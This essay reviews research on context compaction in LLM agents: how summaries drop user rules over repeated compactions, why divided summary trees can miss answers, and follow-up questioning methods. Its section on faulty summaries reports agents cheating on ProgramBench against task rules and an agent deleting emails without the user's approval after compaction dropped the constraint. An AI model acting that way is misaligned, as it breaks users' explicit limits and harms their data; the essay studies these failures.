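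Suppose the insurer in the boat story uses an agent to investigate the wreck, and a compaction produces the false claim that Tomas took the boat out. The agent may then look for witnesses who saw Tomas and never open the weather records. Its next summary will contain more about Tomas and still nothing about a storm, so the false claim will look better supported. But if the weather records are still on disk, the agent can open them later and correct the mistake.

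### What stays in the context

Most programs compact when the window is 90% to 95% full, according to Salle and colleagues. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that the decline in performance on long inputs is a reason to compact sooner.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI, has the model write a "handoff summary for another LLM that will resume the task". *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the full instruction, which requires the summary to cover progress, decisions, constraints, user preferences, remaining steps and critical data. According to Salle and colleagues, Anthropic's documentation describes both compaction and a way to clear old tool results or old reasoning without summarizing them. Anthropic reports that clearing tool results alone improved performance on an internal search test by 29%. Salle and colleagues' version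 of clearing keeps a record of each action, so the agent can repeat the action if it needs the result again.

Programs differ in whether they keep the user's original instructions. *RECAP* (2026), a method for training agents that use compaction, keeps the task prompt word for word, along with the new summary, the agent's last action, and the result of that action. In Salle and colleagues' tests, the summary replaces the whole conversation, so a rule in the user's first message lasts only if every summary restates it.

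### How much survives repeated compaction

In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) scattered 20 project rules through an 88-turn conversation. One rule set a limit of seven retries instead of the usual three. The summaries fully preserved 91% of the rules after one compaction, 62% after two and 46% after three. If each compaction had preserved 91% of the remaining rules, 75% would have survived all three.

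But the summaries also got shorter, from 1/9 of the original length to 1/31. If these ratios refer to the conversation's 23,000 characters, the last summary had about 740 characters, or 37 for each rule, and it also had to describe the work. The shorter length alone might explain much of the loss, and Zahn and Chana don't test for that.

Another of their results is hard to believe. A model condensed 2,000 measurements into about 3,000 characters and then answered 40% of 20 test questions correctly. If the summary held 40% of the measurements, or 800, it would have had fewer than four characters for each, too few for a number like "47.3".

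In *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), a coding agent received ten made-up facts once, in a file that the researchers then deleted. After 108 compactions, the final summary contained none of the facts. In one run, a search accidentally brought all ten back into the context. The next two summaries included all ten, and then the facts disappeared again.

Compacting more often doesn't always lose more information. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) tested an agent that read a long document in chunks and repeatedly overwrote its notes with a summary. The agent lost about half of twelve facts, however often it compacted. An agent that could retrieve passages from the document recalled about 95% of them.

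Details that survive can still change. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) tracked stored memories through repeated rewriting and checked for changes such as a plan becoming something that had already happened. With a Qwen model, 12.0% of memories had changed in this way when the model first extracted them, and 92.6% had changed by the fourth round. At the first step's rate, even five steps would have changed only 47%, so the distortion accelerated. Belem and colleagues found the opposite for radiology sentences.

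### Rules are easier to lose than goals

Salle and colleagues counted the rules missing from an agent's successive summaries on ProgramBench, which tests whether an agent can rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy it can run but not read. The task prompt forbids copying the original, using the internet, or submitting anything derived from the original. On average, 0.92 of these three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth, and 2.65 from the thirtieth, even though the model was instructed to keep constraints when summarizing.

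The researchers attribute the increase to compounding, which is probably part of the cause, but the averages also combine three models that differ in how many rules they leave out. GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51. The two GPT models also compacted often, at 15 to 28 times per run at the lowest threshold. If they supplied most of the later summaries, the average would rise even if no model's summaries got worse.

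The researchers also examined SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between programmers and coding agents. They found 269 user constraints in 44 sessions, and the next summary kept 81% of them. It lost 6% of the requirements for what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suspect that the model includes what it needs to continue the task, and leaves out prohibitions because it can continue without them.

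Summaries can also lose more when the history is longer. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) found that models write summaries of about the same length however long the input is, so a longer history is compressed more. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) inserted constraints into histories from tool-using agents. Summaries of 10,000-token histories kept up to about 90% of the constraints. At 100,000 tokens, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b kept 36% with the better of two prompts.

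An agent that compacts earlier loses less at each compaction but compacts more often. If each of ten short compactions keeps a constraint with probability 0.9, the constraint has a 35% chance of surviving all ten, nearly the same as for one long compaction. Wang and colleagues measured only single compactions, so their results don't show which schedule is better.

### Why task scores often stay the same

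Losing rules does not necessarily lower an agent's score. Salle and colleagues tested compaction thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Raising the threshold cut the average number of compactions to two or fewer, but the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed. On PaperBench, where agents reproduce machine-learning research, GPT-5.3-Codex scored about 0.60 with thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more and 0.38 with a threshold of 160,000. They used only three PaperBench papers, with two runs for each setting.

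They attribute the stable scores to the files on disk. An agent that forgets what it has programmed can read its own code, but it can't recover a rule against using the internet that way. In one variant, the program also saved the full history to a file before each compaction. This didn't improve the scores, so either little of the lost material mattered for them or the agents used the file poorly.

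Agents can do much worse on tasks without such a backup. Salle and colleagues cite an earlier test in which a GPT-5 agent that used compaction scored 70.5 on questions that required searching for documents and 0.1 on a task whose answers depend on almost every line of the input.

Compaction can also change how an agent works. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of data-analysis agents, reports that GPT-5.4 scored 6.4 points higher with compaction on one benchmark. But among agents that tended to stop early, the share of long, repetitive runs rose from 11% to 23%. An agent without a record of a failed attempt may well repeat it.

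Small tests of memory are unreliable because agents' results vary so much between runs. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) tested carrying a small coding agent's last finding across each compaction. In the first 48 pairs of runs, this seemed to raise the share of solved tasks by 8.3 percentage points. In 50 further pairs, it seemed to lower the share by 10.0 points, and across all 98 pairs the difference was −1.0 points. Runs with the same setup gave different outcomes on 19% of the tasks.

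### When an agent acts on a faulty summary

Wang and colleagues tested what an agent does after a rule disappears. They based the test on an incident in February 2026, when a personal assistant called OpenClaw deleted emails belonging to an AI safety director at Meta who had told it to confirm before acting. In the experiment, an agent running on gpt-oss-120b was asked to suggest emails to delete and told "don't act until I tell you to". After compaction, the user asked it to continue but didn't approve any deletions.

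In all 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted emails in 30 of them. The summary left out the constraint in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%). When the summary kept the constraint, the agent deleted emails in 2 of 25 sessions (8%).

When the user repeated the constraint after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. A likely reason is that the summary could change the task as well as omit the constraint, and repeating the constraint doesn't correct the task description. In one session, the summary described the job as deleting promotional and spam emails, when the user had only asked for suggestions.

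However, a broken rule doesn't prove that compaction was to blame. In Salle and colleagues' ProgramBench runs, agents began cheating before the first compaction. They suggest that an agent already breaking a rule may have little reason to restate it, so the cheating may have caused the rule's omission from the summary.

In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) traced how errors spread through whole tasks done by six agents that search the web and write reports. They divided each run into single claims and planned actions, then linked later errors to earlier ones that seemed to support them. For the agents from Google and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that led to others occurred in the first third of the run. Some concentration at the start is expected, because an early error has more later steps to affect.

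In the five agents whose plans were visible, only 0.2% to 1.8% of planned actions were based on an earlier hallucination. The researchers chose 100 tasks that tend to cause hallucinations, so the share may be even lower in ordinary use. But a single misdirected search can determine which pages an agent reads for many steps. The study covers planning, searching and writing together, so it doesn't isolate errors from summarizing.

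### Training a model to keep useful information

A model that writes a running summary normally gets no feedback on whether it kept the right things. In MaxIM, Jeong and colleagues give it two rewards after every update, both calculated using a second model, the critic. The first reward measures how much the summary raises the probability of the correct answers. The second measures how much the old summary and the new text raise the probability of the new summary's words. They do little to raise the probability of invented claims, so the second reward discourages such claims. Partway through training, the researchers phase out both rewards and use only success on the task.

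In the main test, Gemini 2.5 Flash read 338 recent scientific papers in chunks of 500 tokens, up to 25 per paper, and kept a running summary of at most 500 tokens. Another copy of the model then answered five multiple-choice questions per paper from the final summary alone. It earned one point for a correct answer, lost a third of a point for a wrong one and scored zero for replying that it had too little information. The last column of the table covers a separate test on details that appeared only in chunks 3 to 7, after which the summary was updated 13 to 22 more times.

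| How the summarizer learned | Score | Questions left unanswered | Score on early details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 31.30 | 68.1% | 17.35 |
| Imitating good summaries | 38.76 | 59.1% | 12.47 |
| MemAgent, an earlier training method | 52.90 | 46.0% | not reported |
| Rewards for task success only | 54.44 | 43.7% | 32.23 |
| MaxIM | 66.39 | 32.0% | 48.55 |

These figures imply that wrong answers made up less than 2% of the total for every method in the table, so nearly all the lost points came from omissions. But for the summarizer trained by imitation, 11.6% of the claims in its final summaries contradicted the papers. Jeong and colleagues think its errors compounded because it had learned from good summaries and then had to continue from its own.

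More space helped about as much as training. With 2,000 tokens, a summarizer given only instructions scored 64.32, close to MaxIM's score with 500 tokens. MaxIM still kept only about half of the early details.

In a second test, an assistant talked to a simulated user for up to 15 turns. It had only the latest exchange, the user's new message and running notes of up to 1,024 tokens about the user's goals and preferences. Its replies affected what the user wrote next, so a false note could influence the rest of the conversation. Without notes, the assistant's user satisfaction rating averaged 8.58 out of 10. Notes from the summarizer trained only on task success lowered the average by 0.30, MemAgent's lowered it by 0.28 and MaxIM's raised it by 0.05.

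Jeong and colleagues conclude that inaccurate notes can be worse than none, but the ratings support this only partly. Notes written with instructions alone had the most contradictions at the end of the conversations (11.0%), yet they lowered satisfaction by 0.09. The notes that lowered it by 0.30 had fewer (7.0%). The researchers blame mistakes in the middle of conversations, but the contradiction figures describe only the final notes. All the ratings came from another model, GPT-4.1.

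### Adding conclusions without rewriting them

Yan and colleagues' ConCise, a method for answering questions over several searches, does not rewrite earlier conclusions. In each round, the program retrieves three short passages, and the model reasons about them and writes a brief conclusion. The program adds the conclusion to a list and discards the passages and the reasoning. In the next round, the model receives the question, the list and new passages.

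The researchers compared this with keeping everything from earlier rounds. They used two search methods, the prompting-based IRCoT and Search-R1, which is trained with reinforcement learning. Each answered questions from HotpotQA and a similar set, 2WikiMultihopQA, in at most four rounds. By the fourth round, ConCise had reduced the input by 64.6% on average. The next table shows how ConCise changed accuracy, in percentage points.

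| Model | IRCoT, 2Wiki | IRCoT, HotpotQA | Search-R1, 2Wiki | Search-R1, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −1.29 | −4.53 | −0.43 | +2.58 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +16.31 | +7.55 | 0.00 | −1.29 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +13.34 | +18.86 | −3.43 | −3.86 |

The large gains all come from IRCoT with the two models other than GPT-5. Yan and colleagues suggest that IRCoT is more easily distracted by a long history, which a short list of conclusions avoids. The HotpotQA gains may amount to only four and ten questions, because the percentages fit a set of 53. The experiment didn't include a running summary that the model rewrites each round, so it doesn't show whether appending is better than rewriting.

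Appending conclusions gives the model more to read each round. If each round adds a 50-token conclusion, the model reads 50(*t* − 1) tokens of old conclusions in round *t*, and 25*N*(*N* − 1) over *N* rounds. That is 300 tokens over four rounds, but about 25 million over 1,000. A running summary of 500 tokens would add at most 500,000 over 1,000 rounds. Yan and colleagues describe the total input as growing roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, which holds only while the list is short compared with the new passages. After 4,000 rounds the list would fill a context window of 200,000 tokens, and the program would have to drop or compress some of it.

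A list that nobody rewrites also preserves mistakes. In one example, a model was asked which of two films had the director who died first. It first concluded that it couldn't determine this, and it repeated that conclusion in the next two rounds despite new evidence. With the full history, it answered correctly. The first conclusion was true when the model wrote it, but it seems to have made the model less likely to reconsider.

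Keeping the full history doesn't prevent this either. In another example, the model had to name an Australian prime minister born in Stanmore. With the full history, it wrongly chose Robert Menzies in the first round and kept that answer. With ConCise, its first conclusion correctly mentioned Harold Holt, and it stayed with him. Yan and colleagues propose, but have not tested, holding back uncertain conclusions and keeping the passages from the last two rounds, so that the model can check a conclusion before relying on it.

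Appending is better suited to a user's rules, since the user's own words establish them. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages and add any constraints to a list, which the program attached to the summary after compaction. The list kept over 90% of the constraints. Another model then chose between an action that obeyed a constraint and one that broke it. It chose correctly about 54% of the time with the summary alone, hardly better than guessing, and 93% to 96% of the time with the list. But if a user later lifts a rule, the list needs a new entry that cancels the old one.

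## Passing the question down the tree

Each step in a summary tree drops details before anyone has asked about them. If the reader already has a question, the program can include it in every prompt so that each step extracts the information needed to answer it. This often helps, but depending on what the steps return, the tree can still give a wrong answer even when no step makes a mistake.

### What each part has to return

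Suppose several people each hold some numbers and send one short reply to Ana, who has to report something about all the numbers. If she wants the total, each person can send a sum, and adding the sums gives the exact total. If she wants the average, averaging their averages can give the wrong answer. The groups {2, 4} and {9} have averages of 3 and 9, and the average of those is 6, but the average of all three numbers is 5. Ana gets the right average if each person sends a sum and a count, since (6 + 9) / (2 + 1) = 5. She can then send her own total sum and count to someone who is combining more groups, so the method works for any number of levels.

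The median of several groups' medians doesn't always equal the median of all the data, even when every median is calculated correctly. The groups {1, 2, 9}, {3, 4, 5} and {6, 7, 8} have medians of 2, 4 and 7, and the median of those is 4, but the median of all nine numbers is 5.

A different way of combining the replies wouldn't help either. The groups {0, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 5} and {6, 7, 8} also have medians of 2, 4 and 7, but the median of all nine numbers is 4. Ana receives the same three replies in both cases, so any rule she uses gives the wrong answer in at least one.

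A task can therefore be divided only if the replies are sufficient for it. If the parts are *x*₁ to *xₙ*, each part returns *g*(*x*), and the task is to find *f*, there has to be some rule *h* for which

*f*(*x*₁, …, *xₙ*) = *h*(*g*(*x*₁), …, *g*(*xₙ*))

In other words, two texts that produce the same replies must also have the same answer.

When the replies are insufficient, the error can grow with the height of the tree. With nine numbers in groups of three, the median of the medians is at most one place from the true median. With 81 numbers, merged in threes at four levels, the result can be the 16th smallest number instead of the 41st. In the framework of Xu and colleagues, all of this loss belongs to the factor for the division, so a better model can't reduce it.

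### Summaries written before the question

A general summary has to be sufficient for questions nobody has asked yet. One reader may want to know where Ines hid the key, and another when Ruth saw her in the boat. A summary that answered every such question would have to contain nearly the whole story. For a single question, a sufficient reply can be very short. If the question is where Ines hid the key, the first chunk can return "in a tea tin", and most others can return "nothing about the key".

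Including the reader's question in every prompt isn't always enough. In the example with the tin and the drink, two correct replies of "can't tell" leave the parent without the answer, as with the medians. A one-word answer from each chapter to "Which tin is the key in?" and "What does Tomas drink?" would be enough, but someone has to work out those questions first.

### A small test with the question in every prompt

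Wu and colleagues tried this with their book-summarizing model. After each passage, they added an instruction to answer a question, or to summarize the relevant information if the passage didn't contain the answer. They used the same instruction at every level of the tree and tried it on 100 questions from NarrativeQA.

They judged that 29 of the 100 questions could be answered correctly from the final texts, and another 8 could be answered partly or by inference. With ordinary summaries, the figures were 10 and 12. The difference in correct answers is too large to be due to chance.

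But the researchers themselves judged the answers, and they could probably tell which texts came from which method. The model, a version of GPT-3, may also have learned some answers in training. This knowledge is more useful when the model has the question than when it is writing a general summary, so it could explain part of the gain.

Both scores are also lower than they should be, because a substantial share of the questions came with the wrong book or film script, so no method could have answered them from the text.

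The main drawback is that the program has to run the whole tree again for every question. Answering 30 questions about a book means summarizing it 30 times, while a single ordinary tree can serve all 30, though less well.

### Questions that depend on earlier answers

In Wu and colleagues' test, every part received the same question and replied once. Ana can find the true median by asking follow-up questions. She starts with 4, the median of the medians, and asks each person how many of their numbers are 4 or less. The replies for the first set of groups are 2, 2 and 0. That makes four numbers, but the median of nine is the fifth smallest, so she asks how many are 5 or less. The replies are now 2, 3 and 0, so the median is 5.

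The numbers are still in three separate groups, and each reply is still a single number. The method works because counts add up exactly and because Ana chose the second question after seeing the answers to the first. For whole numbers up to a million, she would need at most 20 rounds if she halved the remaining range each time.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes iterated amplification, a training method based on this kind of questioning. A person receives a question that is too hard to answer alone and asks a model an easier subquestion. The person reads the reply, then chooses the next subquestion. After a fixed number of subquestions, the person gives a final answer, and the model learns to produce that answer directly.

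At first, the model's replies are random, and the person can answer only simple questions. Once the model has learned to answer those, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, which it then learns too. The person never has to read the whole source text. For a question about the risks in a hundred-page design, the person would look at small parts of the document as needed and ask the model subquestions about the rest.

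Wu and colleagues describe their summary trees as a form of iterated amplification with a fixed way of dividing the task. Every chunk has to be summarized, whatever the other summaries contain, and no step can go back to check a detail, such as a tea tin.

Christiano and colleagues tested their method on five artificial tasks, with a short program in place of the person. Some of the tasks can be split into smaller parts, as a sum can. For example, to add up a function over all six-digit binary strings that match a pattern, the program fills the first gap in the pattern with 0 and then with 1, and adds the sums for the two new patterns.

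In other tasks, the questions must be asked in order because each depends on the previous answer. Suppose a table lists where each of 64 points leads, and the task is to find where you end up after 40 moves from point *x*. The program asks where 20 moves from *x* lead. If the answer is *y*, it then asks where 20 moves from *y* lead. A tree that cut the table into pieces and summarized each piece once would have to keep nearly every entry, because nobody knows in advance which ones the path will use.

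The models learned all five tasks, at worst slightly more slowly than models trained on the correct answers. They needed 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to divide a question, whereas training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples.

Errors accumulate here too, since answering a hard question requires several correct replies to easier ones. But the program can check some of the replies. To find the distance between two points in a network, it requests the first point on the path and confirms that this point is next to the start. If the replies are inconsistent, it returns a question mark instead of a number. A merging step that receives only summaries has no similar way to check a claim like "Tomas wrecks the boat".

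Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments don't show whether people can divide realistic tasks. The researchers programmed in the correct way to divide each task, and the simplest questions always received correct answers. After training, the model no longer divides the task but receives all the facts at once. It may solve the problem in a completely different way, so the subquestions only have to improve on what the model could do alone.

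### One agent for each document

*SPD-RAG* (Akay, Kartal and colleagues, 2026) sends questions to separate documents instead of chunks of a book. A coordinating model turns the reader's question into a list of things to look for, without seeing the documents. Each document has its own agent, which receives the question and the list, searches only that document, and reports what it finds. Another model call combines the reports.

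They tested it on 102 questions about financial reports and research papers. Each question came with an average of 11 documents and 200,000 to 250,000 tokens, and every document mattered to the answer. GPT-5 scored the answers from 0 to 100. The table compares the method with a model that read everything at once and with an ordinary search across all the documents.

| Type of question | Number | Everything at once | One agent per document | Ordinary search |
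|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a single fact | 27 | 86.6 | 74.2 | 69.7 |
| Comparing documents | 15 | 42.7 | 42.2 | 37.7 |
| Grouping evidence | 49 | 67.1 | 57.2 | 15.4 |
| Reasoning in several steps | 11 | 60.9 | 44.1 | 14.8 |
| All | 102 | 68.0 | 58.1 | 33.0 |

Dividing the documents caused almost no loss on comparison questions. Akay and colleagues explain that these questions mostly need the same few figures from every report, so the replies form a kind of table. The replies were therefore close to sufficient. The largest loss was on questions that needed several steps of reasoning, where what to look for in one document may depend on what another contains. The coordinator writes its list before the search begins and can't add to it later.

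This fits the sufficiency condition well, but the two groups had only 15 and 11 questions. The loss of 12 points on single facts needs another explanation, because one document's agent can report a single fact in full. The document agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and saw only the passages their searches returned, while the full reading used the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. These differences probably account for a good part of the overall gap. On technical papers, the coordinator's instructions were also sometimes too vague, which left the agents' reports incomplete.

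Dividing the work reduced the cost to $0.10 per question, or 38% of the cost of a full reading. The system can also merge reports level by level, but it didn't need to in this test because all the reports fitted into one input. The test therefore didn't measure compounding over several merges.

### Letting the model divide the text

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let the model decide how to divide the text. A program stores the whole text outside the context window, and the model at first receives only basic information about it, such as its length and first few words. The model then writes code that can search the text, cut it up, and send pieces to other copies of the model with questions about them. It sees shortened versions of the results, writes more code, and continues until it has an answer.

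Their OOLONG test contains a long list of questions, each of which belongs to a category according to the kind of answer it wants. The categories don't appear in the text. To find how many questions want an abbreviation, a model might write something like this:

```
total = 0
for entry in entries:
    label = ask_model("Which category fits this question? " + entry)
    if label == "abbreviation":
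        total += 1
```

Each call returns one label, and labels are enough for counting. The task in a harder version, OOLONG-Pairs, is to list all pairs of entries that meet some condition. The number of pairs grows with the square of the list's length, but code can go through them once the labels exist.

In the next table, "levels of calls" means how deep the calls can go. With one level, the copies only answer, and with two or three, they can also write code and make their own calls. The scores are out of 100.

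| Method | GPT-5, OOLONG | GPT-5, Pairs | Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | Qwen3-Coder, Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text in one prompt | 44.0 | 0.1 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| Agent with compaction | 46.0 | 0.1 | 44.1 | 0.3 |
| Code without calls | 36.0 | 43.9 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| One level of calls | 56.0 | 58.0 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Two levels | 56.5 | 65.5 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| Three levels | 58.0 | 76.0 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

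Calling copies of itself clearly helped GPT-5, and deeper levels of calls helped it further on the pairs task. Qwen3-Coder did worse on OOLONG with two or three levels of calls than with one. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to mistakes in its code, which spread when the copies wrote code too.

The agent in the compaction rows probably never had to summarize anything, so those rows show little about the effects of compaction. The agent compacts only when its context fills up. GPT-5's window held 272,000 tokens, and the texts had about 131,000 in OOLONG and 32,000 in OOLONG-Pairs.

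The researchers' set of questions about 1,000 documents, with 6 to 11 million tokens in total, is a better test of lossy summaries. GPT-5 scored 70.5 with compaction, though a much smaller model wrote the summaries. It scored 88.0 with code alone and 91.3 with one level of calls, so most of the advantage over compaction came from keeping the original text and searching it. The difference was smaller for Qwen3-Coder, which scored 38.0 with compaction, 46.0 with code alone and 44.7 with one level of calls.

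How the model first divides a task also matters. Zhang and colleagues found that models often recovered from a bad first attempt but did better overall after a good one. They also tested GPT-5.2 on problems made of many connected steps. It solved 38.7% directly, 50.6% with code and calls, and 65.6% when the prompt also contained hints on how to divide the problems. On the mathematics problems, code and calls lowered the score from 26.0% to 5.6%, and the hints raised it to 32.0%. So the same method could help or hurt, depending on whether the model knew how to divide the task.

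### A replication with mixed results

In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) repeated two of the tests with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, using only 20 questions per condition and one run of each. On OOLONG, DeepSeek scored 0 with the whole text in its prompt, 42.1 with one level of calls and 33.7 with two. Kimi scored 86.6, 60.0 and 55.0 in the same three conditions.

The paper presents DeepSeek's improvement as support for the original result, but according to its appendix, DeepSeek had found the answers without any calls and scored 0 because it gave them in long explanations instead of the required format. The improvement may therefore be mostly in formatting.

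Kimi's decline is better evidence against dividing a text that a model can already handle. These texts had at most about 65,000 tokens, half as many as in the original test. But some of Kimi's failures also came from formatting errors, such as returning code that would print the answer instead of the answer itself.

Both models also got worse at finding a number hidden in irrelevant text, which they had done perfectly in a single reading. With two levels of calls, DeepSeek's score fell to 70%, and its average time rose from 3.6 seconds to 344.5. An extra level of calls can also lead a model to answer from its training instead of the source text. In one case, DeepSeek was supposed to find the "special magic numbers" in the text but listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics.

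### Is division itself the problem?

Summary trees could fail because nobody can understand a book from separate parts, since what one page means depends on all the others. Or the problem may be limited to trees that divide the book at fixed points and summarize each part once, with no way to go back to the part with another question.

The median is a counterexample to the broader claim. One reply from each of the three groups isn't enough to determine it, but asking the same groups follow-up questions is. Similarly, a model that can return to the early chapters can still find the tea tin.

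However, division is useful only if short replies and a reasonable number of questions are enough. A model that can ask about anything could request every word in turn, but it would then need room for the whole text and would have divided nothing. Christiano and colleagues themselves say that solving the parts separately can be much less efficient than considering a problem as a whole.

If one-way reporting is the main problem, follow-up questions should remove most of the disadvantage compared with a single reading. On OOLONG, GPT-5 did better with follow-up questions than with a single reading, while Kimi did best when given the whole text. Neither result is much evidence about novels, because OOLONG questions have definite answers and an obvious way to divide the work, and a request for a good summary of a novel has neither.

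Asking in sequence creates another way for errors to compound. If each of ten questions depends on the previous answer, and each answer has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. A wrong early answer can send every later question to the wrong part of the text, as with the insurer's agent investigating the wreck.

For questions with definite answers, the evidence favours the narrower conclusion that fixed, one-way trees are the problem. Somebody still has to know what to ask, which remains a serious objection in the case of general summaries.

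### Looking for a theme nobody has asked about

If a resentment builds up only through tiny hints, there may be no late chapter that prompts a model to go back and look for it. But the model may not need to know the theme in advance. In the earlier calculation, where each leaf summary kept its hint with probability 0.05 and a merge needed three hints, the resentment had only about a 21% chance of being noticed. Suppose the prompt for every chunk also asks for any sign of how the characters feel about each other, and this raises the probability of keeping a hint to 0.2. The chance that the resentment is noticed in at least one merge is then over 99.9%. The model can then check all 200 chunks for that resentment specifically.

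This assumes that a model can recognize each hint from its own chunk. Ines passing the salt without looking up may suggest resentment only to a reader who remembers how she behaved at breakfast ten chapters earlier. In that case, no prompt for a single chunk can help much, because the gesture, like the tin and the drink, isn't informative alone. Someone has to read the distant passages together, and choosing which ones to combine already requires some idea of the theme.

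A model with a large enough context window could read the whole novel once to suggest themes, then check them with separate questions. It might still miss the resentment, but it would have all the hints in its input.

Specific questions carry their own risk, because asking a model about resentment can make it report resentment that isn't there. If a model wrongly reports resentment in 10% of chunks, it will report about 20 cases in a book of 200 chunks that contains none, and a merging step could easily turn those into a theme. Asking the same question about two characters who are clearly fond of each other would give a baseline. If the model also reports about 20 cases for them, the 20 reports about Ines and Tomas are no evidence that she resents him.
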